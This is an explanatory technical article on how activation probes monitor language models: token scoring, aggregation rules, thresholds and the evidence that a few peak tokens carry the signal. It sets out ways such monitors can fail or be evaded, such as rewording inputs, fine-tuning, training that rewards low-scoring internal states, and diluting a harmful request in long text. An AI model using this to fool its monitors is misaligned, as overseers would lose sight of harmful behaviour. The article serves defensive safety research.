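# The robustness of activation monitors that rely on a few peak tokens

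## How an activation monitor turns token scores into an alarm

An activation monitor is a safety device for a large language model, an AI system that answers questions and writes text. While the model works, the monitor reads the numbers the model computes internally, scores each token (a short piece of text) for some property such as harmful intent, and raises an alarm when the scores are high enough. The alarm may block the reply or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions automated safeguards and human review. In many monitors the alarm depends on a handful of very high scores in a text that otherwise scores low, so lowering those few scores could prevent the alarm.

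A monitor's classification can depend on a single word. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. One user, who had picked up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, asked a question that the monitor classified as high-stakes. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the monitor classified the same question as low-stakes. The word caused a false alarm here, but a harmful request might also go undetected if its one telling word were removed.

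### From a token to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer processes the output of the layer before it and produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. McKenzie and colleagues monitored Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. Their monitor read the activations from layer 31.

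The numbers in an activation come without labels. To get something usable out of them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of token number $t$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the products. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on many texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless" until the harmful ones tend to score higher. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation points that way. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this form, without the constant, and calls the direction a concept vector. Many monitors then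 squeeze $z_t$ into the range from 0 to 1 so that it reads like a probability, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

The model computes each activation from its token and everything that came earlier, so the word "agent" has a different activation in a paragraph on nerve gas than in one on selling a house. A peak token, meaning a token whose score is far above most others in the text, can therefore be as ordinary as a comma, if it comes at a point where it has become clear where the sentence is heading. Some probes also have their own memory. The probe described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), built at the company Reflection AI, updates a running state at each token, so its scores also reflect earlier messages.

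Developers use probes largely because they need little computation. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that has to process every token of the conversation itself. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed while answering, so it only has to multiply and add. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated that a linear probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while one pass through a separate small model, with 4 billion parameters, needs roughly 8 billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than the language-model monitors they tested. Probes can still slow a working system slightly. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% drop in output speed with 64 simultaneous users and the probe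 running on its own graphics processor. Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini, and Anthropic uses one to help guard Claude.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The monitor raises an alarm when a text's score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

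Researchers use AUROC to compare probes without choosing a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing yields 50% and a perfect ordering yields 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales.

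However, AUROC can make a monitor look more useful than it is, because it covers every possible threshold, including those at which a third or half of all harmless texts would set off the alarm. No public service could run with that many false alarms. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached an average AUROC above 91% on conversations quite unlike their training data, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best of them caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%.

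Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a hundred of them are harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all hundred harmful conversations, only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their tests so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their finished system flagged 0.05% of queries.

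Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) applied the same priority in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate. The false-positive rate on harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, counted less than half as much as a miss rate.

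Published false-positive rates depend on which harmless transcripts were tested. Alfano and colleagues allowed their monitor to flag up to 5% of harmless transcripts, well above 0.1%, but they had picked difficult ones, and the rate on everyday chat may be far lower. With this 5% limit, the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. The tolerable rate also depends on what the alarm does. McKenzie and colleagues think that a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could be reasonable in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more, and the user never notices the first alarm.

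To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, a monitor needs a threshold that 99.9% of harmless texts stay under, which puts it among the highest scores that harmless texts produce. How well the monitor detects harmful texts then depends mainly on how their scores compare with those of the highest-scoring harmless texts, and typical texts matter very little.

### Seven ways to add up the scores

An activation monitor consists of a probe, an aggregation rule and a threshold. The probe scores each token, so a text of 3,000 tokens produces 3,000 scores. The aggregation rule and the threshold turn these scores into one verdict. A different rule can reverse the verdict even when the probe and the threshold stay the same.

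Take an invented text of ten tokens with these scores:

−2, −1, −1, 0, **6**, 1, −1, −2, 2, −1

The table applies the common rules to it, and any result above 2.5 raises an alarm. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of tokens.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} z_t$ | 0.1 | no |
| Last token | $z_n$ | −1 | no |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 6 | yes |
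| Maximum of rolling means, window $M=3$ | $\max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$ | 2.3 | no |
| Average of the top $K=3$ | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} z_t$ | 3.0 | yes |
| Softmax-weighted, temperature $\tau=1$ | $\sum_t a_t z_t$ with $a_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$ | 5.9 | yes |
| Softmax-weighted, $\tau=5$ | same formula | 1.6 | no |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t a_t (v \cdot x_t)$ with $a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$ | depends on $q$ and $v$ | – |

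The ten scores alone are not enough to determine which verdict is right. The maximum has produced a false positive if the text is a chemistry student's question with one alarming term, but the mean has missed a harmful instruction if the text is an otherwise harmless-looking page with one in the middle. Using the same threshold of 2.5 for both rules is also a simplification. In practice, developers set a separate threshold for each rule based on the false-positive rate they want, so a mean of 0.1 could be alarming if harmless texts usually average −1.

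If the 6 is lowered to 1 and the other nine scores stay the same, the maximum falls from 6 to 2, the average of the top three from 3.0 to 1.3, and the softmax result at temperature 1 to 1.2. All three alarms disappear. The mean moves only from 0.1 to −0.4. A monitor is peak-based when its alarm depends in this way on the highest token score or scores, and the concern about robustness applies primarily to such monitors.

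Smoothing means averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens before looking for a peak, most commonly with a rolling mean. In the example, the rolling mean reduces the isolated 6 to 2.3, because the tokens on either side score 0 and 1. If three adjacent tokens had each scored 4, the highest rolling mean would have been 4 and the alarm would have sounded. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens, *When Do Model Internals Help? (2026)* used 16, and Kramár and colleagues used 10. A longer window protects better against stray spikes but dilutes a short harmful passage more.

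The top-K rule guards against a lone spike differently, since the highest-scoring tokens can lie anywhere in the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) combined this rule with smoothing by averaging the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then taking the mean of the eight highest window averages.

Softmax weighting falls between the mean and the maximum. Every token contributes, but a token's weight grows exponentially with its score, at a rate set by the temperature $\tau$. The result approaches the maximum as $\tau$ nears zero and the mean as $\tau$ becomes very large. McKenzie and colleagues used a temperature of 5. As the table shows, the choice of temperature alone can determine whether a softmax monitor is peak-based.

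Attention weighting separates a token's score from how much that score counts, which the other rules keep together. One learned list of numbers, $v$, gives each token its score, and another, $q$, determines the score's weight. EleutherAI, a research group that published code for such probes, describes versions that use several of these pairs in parallel. The separation can prevent a false alarm on a harmless text, but it can also make the monitor miss a harmful one. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. The alarm still depends on a few tokens, but not necessarily those with the highest scores.

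In this literature, "maximum" can also mean a maximum taken over activations instead of token scores. Some researchers aggregate the activations first and then apply the probe, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples (2026)*. With the mean and a linear probe, the order makes no difference, because the score of the average activation equals the average of the scores. The order does matter with the maximum. Pooling the activations first takes the highest value across tokens for each of the thousands of numbers in the activation, so the result is a composite that belongs to no single token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations (2026)*, which pools this way, finds that it strengthens signals present in only a few tokens and is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. The maximum over token scores has the same strength and weakness, but it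 can be traced to a single peak token.

No rule performs best on every task. In the tests of McKenzie and colleagues, the attention, softmax and mean rules did best, and the last token consistently did badly. The maximum came close to the best rules on one set of medical conversations, perhaps because the stakes there depended on specific words. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read? (2026)*, by contrast, the last token reached an average AUROC of 95.2% across 20 domains of compliance checking, compared with 88.5% for the maximum and 85.3% for the mean. EleutherAI found that the mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. These results may differ because the evidence appears in different places in different tasks. The last token's activation draws on everything before it, so it can summarize a short text quite well, but it may retain little trace of a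 single sentence in a long document.

A monitor that watches a reply as the model writes it cannot wait for the final token, so it checks the score at every step and sounds the alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. Alfano and colleagues show a harmful request in which the score climbs from near zero within 19 tokens and triggers the alarm as soon as it crosses the threshold. Checking at every step amounts to taking a maximum over time, however the running score is computed. Developers therefore smooth that score. Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average, $e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$, in which $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and each new token score $z_t$ shifts the running value $e_t$. The system needs to store only one number between tokens.

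The aggregation rule also shapes the probe during training. Training labels usually apply to a whole conversation or passage, so the rule determines which tokens' scores training adjusts. Alfano and colleagues describe the extreme case, a training objective that uses only the highest score in each passage. It pushes at least one token to score high in a harmful passage and lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm in a harmless one. This teaches the probe to produce peaks, so some of the concentration of evidence in a few tokens may come from the monitor's design rather than from the language model.

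### Three ways for a peak to fall

The input is the most accessible way to change a score, because anyone who can type a message to the model can change the words, and the activations change with them. A spelling mistake or an unusual style may lower a score by accident. McKenzie and colleagues note that deliberate attacks on a particular probe often require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

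Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, changes the model's weights. It requires either a copy of the weights, which anyone can download for some models, or a service that lets customers train their own version. After fine-tuning, the same text can produce different activations. He and colleagues examined one hostile case, in which fine-tuning had taught models to converse in ciphers. A firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service might also change the activations without knowing that the probe exists.

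Training a model further can weaken a monitor without any outside attacker. Developers often train their models by rewarding answers that they rate highly, and the internal representations may drift as a result. A frozen probe, which isn't updated during this training, then applies old weights to new activations. The risk is greater if an alarm lowers the reward, because training then favours internal states that score low, whether or not the behaviour has improved. Only the developer has this kind of access, and the developer is also the party that relies on the monitor. In May 2026, AISI listed internal activations among five sources of information about AI systems that could become less useful for oversight.

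Researchers disagree about how much a monitor should rely on its highest token scores, since those scores can fall. Goldberg et al. believe that a few very high-scoring tokens provide the most reliable evidence, and that including weaker ones adds noise. He et al. want several stretches of a text to support an alarm, because a few salient tokens can otherwise outweigh a harmless context. Cunningham et al. combine their probe with a separate classifier that reads the text, which reflects the view that no probe should decide alone.

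## The view that a few peak tokens carry the reliable evidence

The case for trusting the highest scores rests mainly on Goldberg and colleagues, who studied how concepts such as "wood" or "anger" appear in a model's activations. A concept vector gives every token a score, but high scores only partly match the tokens that belong to the concept. In a model that processes images, a token is a small patch of the picture. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog received fairly high scores for "person", although no person was in the picture, and many parts of the car scored no higher for "car" than the background did. But a few peak tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators, scored extremely high, and only for concepts that were present.

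### Most tokens of a concept score like unrelated ones

Goldberg and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing the scores of tokens that annotators had marked as part of a concept with the scores of tokens from samples without the concept. They calculated the share of concept tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of the unrelated tokens. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of images labelled by material, this share grew through the early layers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and levelled off in the middle ones. It averaged about 40% at best, so most concept tokens scored in a range that unrelated tokens also reach. The share was generally lower on text.

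Coarse labels probably explain some of this. In the emotional Reddit comments that Goldberg and colleagues used, every word of a joyful comment is labeled "joy", even "the" and "of". But many patches that show only wood, such as those from the middle of a wooden table, also scored low.

Most of the OpenSurfaces images that contained a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile. This alone is weak evidence, because if token scores were independent, an unrelated image with 100 tokens would also have about an 87% chance of containing one. It is more important that a small group of concept tokens moved far above the unrelated tokens in later layers, while most concept tokens stayed where they were relative to the unrelated ones. A monitor could therefore use a threshold much higher than the 98th percentile.

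These peaks are more likely to come from the model than from the monitor's training. Training a monitor only on the highest score in each passage might create peaks, but Goldberg and colleagues used no aggregation rule in training. They trained their concept vectors on individual labelled tokens or averaged the activations of positive examples.

### How attention can stretch the top of the distribution

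Goldberg and colleagues trace the peaks to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over the text's tokens and adds the result to that token's activation. One set of the head's learned weights controls how much each token counts in the average, and another controls what the head adds.

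The theory describes an idealised head in which both sets involve a single direction, the concept vector. Two tokens that both score high for the concept attend strongly to each other, and the head adds more of the same concept to them. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ before the layer, its score afterwards is

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

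$\gamma$ sets how strongly the concept affects attention, and $\lambda$ sets how much the head adds. A token with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a large addition. A token with a score of zero attends to all tokens equally, so it receives only $\lambda$ times the plain average.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes what this does to the gap $\Delta$ between any two tokens:

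$$\Delta' = (1 + \lambda\gamma \overline{V})\,\Delta$$

Here $\overline{V}$ is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the range between the two tokens' scores. In the proof, the update is a function of a token's own score. The slope of the update is 1 plus $\lambda\gamma$ times the attention-weighted variance, because the slope of an attention-weighted average is $\gamma$ times that variance. Integrating this slope from the lower score to the higher one gives the new gap. The variance is positive unless all scores are equal, so every gap grows.

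If all gaps grew at the same rate, however, the distribution would only get wider, and no group of tokens would break away from the rest. Theorem 3.4 gives the condition under which the gaps at the top grow faster. It concerns the curvature of the update function $T$:

$$T''(s) = \lambda\gamma^2\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\!\left[(s_j - \bar{s})^3\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}$ uses the attention weights of a token with score $s$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean score under the same weights. The cubed term measures skew and is positive when a few scores lie far above the mean and most lie a little below it. In that case the slope of the update increases with the score, so a gap between two high-scoring tokens grows faster than an equal gap between two lower-scoring ones.

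A small example makes this concrete. Let ten tokens have the scores 2, 1 and eight zeros, with $\lambda = \gamma = 0.5$. For the top token, the attention weights are proportional to $e^2$, $e^1$ and, for each of the zeros, 1. Its weighted average is

$$\frac{7.39 \times 2 + 2.72 \times 1}{7.39 + 2.72 + 8} \approx 0.97$$

The head adds half of this, so the score rises from 2 to about 2.48. The same calculation raises the score of 1 to about 1.29 and each zero to 0.15. The layer therefore widens the gap between the scores that started at 2 and 1 from 1 to 1.20, and the gap between the scores that started at 1 and 0 from 1 to 1.14.

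If seven of the zeros are removed, leaving only 2, 1 and 0, the three scores become about 2.79, 1.66 and 0.50. The upper gap grows to 1.13 and the lower one to 1.16, so the lower gap is now the larger one. Without many low-scoring tokens to pull the mean down, the weighted scores lose their positive skew, and the condition of Theorem 3.4 fails. In this model, a concept that a few tokens express against a neutral background therefore forms peaks more readily than one that runs through the entire text.

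### Why the peaks would not last forever

The same process eventually works against the peaks. The table shows the update applied to the ten tokens four times, as if the model had four identical layers.

| Layers passed | Top token | Second token | Each of the other eight | Upper gap | Lower gap | Second token as a share of the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
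| 1 | 2.48 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 52% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.80 | 0.42 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 54% |
| 3 | 4.87 | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 60% |
| 4 | 7.30 | 5.24 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 72% |

The upper gap becomes larger than the other over the first two layers, is only slightly larger after the third, and is clearly smaller after the fourth. By then both leading tokens give over 90% of their attention to the top token, so they receive nearly the same addition and the relative difference between them shrinks. Goldberg and colleagues call this equalization. Once attention has concentrated on one token, the relative distance to that token shrinks by a factor of about $1/(1+\lambda)$ per layer, which is a third in this example.

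Peaks therefore appear at an intermediate stage, and the theory explains them only if real models stop before equalization becomes dominant. Goldberg and colleagues argue that they do, because models have a limited number of layers and noise slows the process. They also ran a simulation that passed 200 artificial tokens through the same constructed head 100 times. A stronger head widened the gaps faster but brought equalization sooner. Noise delayed both effects and, in some runs, temporarily shrank the gaps.

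Noise is a serious complication because real heads respond to much more than one concept. Suppose noise can shift the terms $\gamma s_i s_j$ in the attention formula by at most $\Xi$. The equation for the gap then has an error of up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(e^{4\Xi}-1)$ times the distance between the highest and lowest scores, plus a fixed amount for everything else in the layer. With $\Xi = 0.1$, the first part is at most $\lambda/4$ times that distance. With $\Xi = 0.5$, it can exceed $3\lambda$ times that distance. These are worst cases, but they mean that only tokens already well separated are guaranteed to move further apart, and two tokens with similar scores may even swap order.

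The theory is also harder to apply to text because its update equation lets every token attend to every other, whereas in a model such as Llama a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Tokens at different positions in such a model average over different sets of scores, but the proof compares tokens that average over the same set. Goldberg and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory starts from scores that are already skewed, so it explains how a small asymmetry grows but not where it comes from.

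### Looking for the heads in real models

Since the theory depends on an idealised head, Goldberg and colleagues checked whether models contain heads like it. They measured how well each head lined up with a concept and compared the result with 5,000 random directions. Every concept had at least one significantly aligned head in every model they tested, with a median of six. The aligned heads were most common in early and middle layers, where the share of concept tokens above the 98th percentile also rises fastest.

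They then switched heads off, starting with the best aligned, and compared this with switching off the same number of heads in 64 random orders. They measured the difference between the average score of the top 5% of tokens and that of tokens in the middle of the distribution. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, switching off the best-aligned heads first reduced this difference more than a random order did. The three exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV", all in the image model CLIP.

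This is good evidence that the aligned heads help separate extreme tokens from typical ones, but it covers only one layer at a time. Goldberg and colleagues measured the difference immediately after the layer they altered, so they didn't measure how much of a peak several layers later is due to these heads, or test whether a detector would stop working without them.

### Massive activations are something else

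Language models also produce extreme values that have little to do with concepts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied "massive activations", in which a few of the numbers in a token's activation are several orders of magnitude larger than usual. These spikes also affect only a few tokens, so they are easy to confuse with concept peaks.

Spikes depend mostly on a token's position. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed at the start of a text. For Llama 2 7B, the count was 31,887 of 32,000 tokens. The same tokens rarely spiked later in the text. Full stops and line breaks also commonly produce spikes. Sun and colleagues explain that the first token spikes because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text,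 which turns its activation towards a direction that a later part of the layer amplifies enormously. After the model rescales the result, first tokens with quite different meanings look almost identical.

A concept peak, by contrast, is a large score along one concept vector, and it doesn't require any single number in the activation to be unusually large. Goldberg and colleagues plotted where their peak tokens occurred and found no preference for any relative position in the text or image. Massive activations also seem unnecessary. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step in each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better than one trained without it.

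Confusing the two could make a monitor that takes the maximum unreliable. Suppose a probe gives a weight of just 0.01 to one of the affected numbers, which reaches 3,800 at the first token. This would add 38 to the first token's score in every text, harmful or harmless, and hide any genuine peak. Developers can reduce this risk by rescaling the activations before they train the probe, as Goldberg and colleagues did, or by leaving the first token out of the maximum.

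### How well the maximum detects a concept

On this view, a detector should check whether any token exceeds a high threshold, which amounts to the maximum rule. Goldberg and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an image-and-text model, on CLIP, and on Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which turns text into vectors. The image datasets were COCO (everyday scenes), Pascal (objects and their parts) and OpenSurfaces. The text datasets were 8,868 school essays with marked counterclaims and rebuttals (PERSUADE), 2,232 customer reviews of Apple's El Capitan operating system, and 5,427 Reddit comments labelled by emotion (GoEmotions).

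They reported the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1. For the maximum and each alternative rule, the layer and threshold were those that gave the best F1 on separate validation data. The table shows the results for Llama with linear probes. "Summary vector" is a separate probe that used a special summary token for images and the average activation for texts. "Asking the model" means asking Llama the question directly and counting only "Yes" as positive.

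| Dataset | Last token | Mean score | Summary vector | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | **0.83** |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | **0.57** |
| Pascal | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | **0.82** |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | **0.64** |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | **0.70** |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | **0.45** |

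The maximum performed best on all six datasets, by as much as 14 points on COCO. With two models for each dataset and four ways of finding concept vectors, it had the highest F1 in 47 of 48 comparisons, and in the remaining one the error margins overlapped. But its F1 for emotions was only 0.45, which means that the detector missed many cases, raised many false alarms, or both.

The design of the Reddit test favoured the maximum. Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o surround each emotional comment with neutral sentences, and about three quarters of the texts were meant to end in neutral filler. The last token was therefore usually outside the emotional part, and the filler also lowered the mean. But they did not pad the essays or the reviews, where the maximum still beat the strongest alternative by 9 and 12 points respectively.

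The maximum did less well on sarcasm. On a set of 1,734 sarcastic and sincere posts, also expanded by GPT-4o, it came first in only one of eight configurations, although the error margins overlapped in four of the others. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the artificial text caused this but aren't sure. Another possible explanation is that sarcasm depends on how a whole sentence relates to its situation, so no small group of words reveals it. If so, the result matters for safety, because harmful intent may depend on context in the same way. But counterclaims and rebuttals also depend on context, and the maximum detected them better than the other methods did.

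### The top 5 to 10%

A maximum could work well even if most concept tokens scored high, so its better performance in the comparison doesn't prove that the evidence is sparse. Goldberg and colleagues therefore kept the maximum rule and varied the threshold. They set it so that a chosen share of concept tokens in the validation data exceeded it, and measured F1 for each share.

F1 usually peaked when the threshold let through only the top 5–10% of concept tokens. It fell sharply as the threshold was lowered, because more unrelated tokens also passed. If the two groups were well separated, a threshold could let through 90% of concept tokens without lowering F1. The best share varied somewhat across concepts and layers, but it was hardly ever 50% or more.

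Tuning the threshold for each concept helped but was often unnecessary. With a fixed share of 10%, the detector still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, including the sarcasm set and a set of artificial images. On the eighth, the school essays, its F1 dropped from 0.64 to 0.52, below the summary vector's 0.55. A developer who can't tune the threshold on realistic examples might therefore lose the advantage of using the maximum altogether.

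Concept vectors from sparse autoencoders did not follow the pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, and the directions in this dictionary can serve as concept vectors. Detection with them was competitive, but it worked about equally well whether a small or a large share of the concept tokens passed the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because the training already favours sparse values, which leaves less noise for a strict threshold to remove. This suggests that the need to rely on extreme scores depends partly on how researchers obtain the concept vector.

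The peak tokens also seem to fall where the concept appears. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the activations of the peak tokens in each sample and used nine existing methods to find which parts of the sample best explained that average. With all nine methods, the resulting maps matched the human annotations on COCO and the school essays at least as well as maps based on the general concept vector did. In one picture, the map for the general "person" vector covered jars and pans, while the map from the peak tokens stayed closer to the person.

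The experiment on thresholds shows that a single token with a middling score is poor evidence. It does not show that one token is enough or that the others should be ignored. Several tokens with fairly high scores might be good evidence together, but Goldberg and colleagues did not test that. Their comparison left out averaging the top few scores, smoothing and attention weighting, which are the obvious alternatives for a working monitor.

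Using F1 also limits what we can conclude about safety from the results, because a threshold that maximises F1 can allow far more false alarms than a public service would accept. For example, an F1 of 0.70 could come from 70% precision and 70% recall, in which case 3 in 10 alarms would be false even in a collection where the concept is fairly common. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would require a much higher threshold, at which the rules could rank differently.

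The tests were also limited to concepts such as buses, wood, gratitude and slow downloads. None of them was harmful intent, which people can express in ordinary words. Nobody was trying to keep the scores down either, since a customer who complains about an update has no reason to hide the complaint from a probe. An attacker does have a reason, and may have few peaks to remove, because most samples had no more than about one peak token for every five tokens of the concept. The experiments are good evidence that peaks are informative in ordinary text and images, but they don't show whether peaks remain when someone has a motive to avoid them.

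### A second test on company reports

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* gives some further support for the maximum. It tested probes on sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of the three ESG topics (environmental, social and governance). For each of four language models, the researchers trained a linear probe on every layer but the earliest and combined the layers' scores into one prediction. They did this separately using the last token's activation, the average activation and the maximum.

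The maximum gave the best result on two of the three topics, by small margins. For social matters, Qwen-3-8B classified 92.2% of the sentences correctly with the maximum, 91.1% with the average and 90.3% with the last token. For governance, the maximum reached 86.4% at best, and the best of the researchers' other primary settings reached 86.3%. For environmental matters, the last token led by 95.1% to 95.0%. The margins of error were between 1 and 1.6 points, so only the lead on social matters is large enough to suggest a real difference.

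The 86.3% also came from the maximum, but in Qwen-3-14B. The 86.4% came from Llama-3.1-8B, so it is fairer to compare it with the 86.0% that the last token reached in the same model.

This study can't directly confirm the importance of single peak tokens, because it took the maximum over activations rather than token scores. The texts were also single sentences, which contain little neutral material to dilute an average. Still, the result suggests that the strongest values in a text can hold information that averaging weakens.

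The same study also found that the average was usually better than the maximum at measuring how much of a paragraph was about a topic. The researchers assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and checked whether those with more such sentences scored higher. They compared the average with whichever rule had done best on the validation data. That rule was the maximum in six combinations of model and topic, and in five of the six the average tracked the number of relevant sentences more closely. For governance in Qwen-3-8B, the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences (1 if both give the same order) was 0.82 with the average and 0.61 with the maximum.

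The better rule therefore depends on the monitor's purpose. An average is more suitable for estimating how much of a document concerns weapons, for example, while the maximum is better if a single dangerous instruction should trigger an alert, however much harmless text surrounds it.

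## Why long texts favour monitors that read peaks

A dangerous instruction may appear in a chat message of 20 tokens or among a million tokens of attached software projects. On short conversations, some monitors that use every token's score detect danger better than one that takes only the maximum. On very long prompts, a monitor that takes the mean score misses nearly every attack, while monitors that read peaks catch most of them.

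### Averages work well on short conversations

In tests on high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention weighting, softmax weighting and the mean were the three best rules, with similar results. They trained every probe on synthetic examples of about 100 tokens and tested it on outside datasets, including doctors' notes and chatbot conversations. Attention weighting had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 95%, but softmax weighting was slightly ahead on the final test data.

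McKenzie and colleagues think these three rules did well because they use every token, and the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. That can only be part of the reason. A token's activation reflects everything before it, so even a single peak token carries some context.

Text length probably mattered too. The average length ranged from 23 tokens, in a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, to 804, in conversations where a model used software tools. In a 23-token prompt, one telling word makes up more than 4% of the text, so averaging across tokens loses little of its signal.

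Even so, harmless text could lower the attention probe's score for a harmful prompt. For example, one of McKenzie and colleagues' test prompts asked for a three-day travel plan for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

### How an average loses a short request

Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score 8, and every other token in the text scores −1. In a text of $n$ tokens, the mean is

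$$\frac{20 \times 8 - (n-20)}{n} = -1 + \frac{180}{n}$$

The table shows the effect of lengthening the harmless part. For the attention-weighted average, each token of the request is assumed to get $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of any other token.

| Tokens in the text | Mean | Attention-weighted average | Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 7.76 | 8 | 8 |
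| 1,000 | −0.82 | 5.77 | 8 | 8 |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | 1.06 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.97 | 8 | 8 |

This loss of signal is called dilution. A lower threshold for long texts wouldn't solve the problem, because the request raises the mean of a million-token text by only 0.00018. If the harmless scores vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 2, the means of harmless texts of that length have a standard deviation of 0.002, 11 times the effect of the request. At 1,000 tokens the request is still detectable, because it raises the mean by 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.06. Real texts also differ in topic, so their means vary even more.

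Attention weighting resists dilution for longer, but it eventually fails because the weights always add up to 1. Each harmless token takes a small share of the weight, and in a million-token text those shares together outweigh the shares of the request's 20 tokens. To keep half the weight on the request, the probe would need an exponent of about 10.8 instead of 5. Training on short texts does little to push the exponent that high, because an exponent of 5 already puts 97% of the weight on the request in a 100-token text.

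### Later text cannot lower a recorded score

The maximum has another advantage in models with causal attention, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Adding text at the end leaves all earlier activations unchanged. If the probe also uses only the text so far, the earlier token scores stay the same, and the running maximum

$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

can rise but never fall. Someone who has typed a request that crosses the threshold can't undo the alarm by pasting a long harmless document after it.

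An average has no such protection. Kramár and colleagues derive a formula for updating an attention-weighted average one token at a time:

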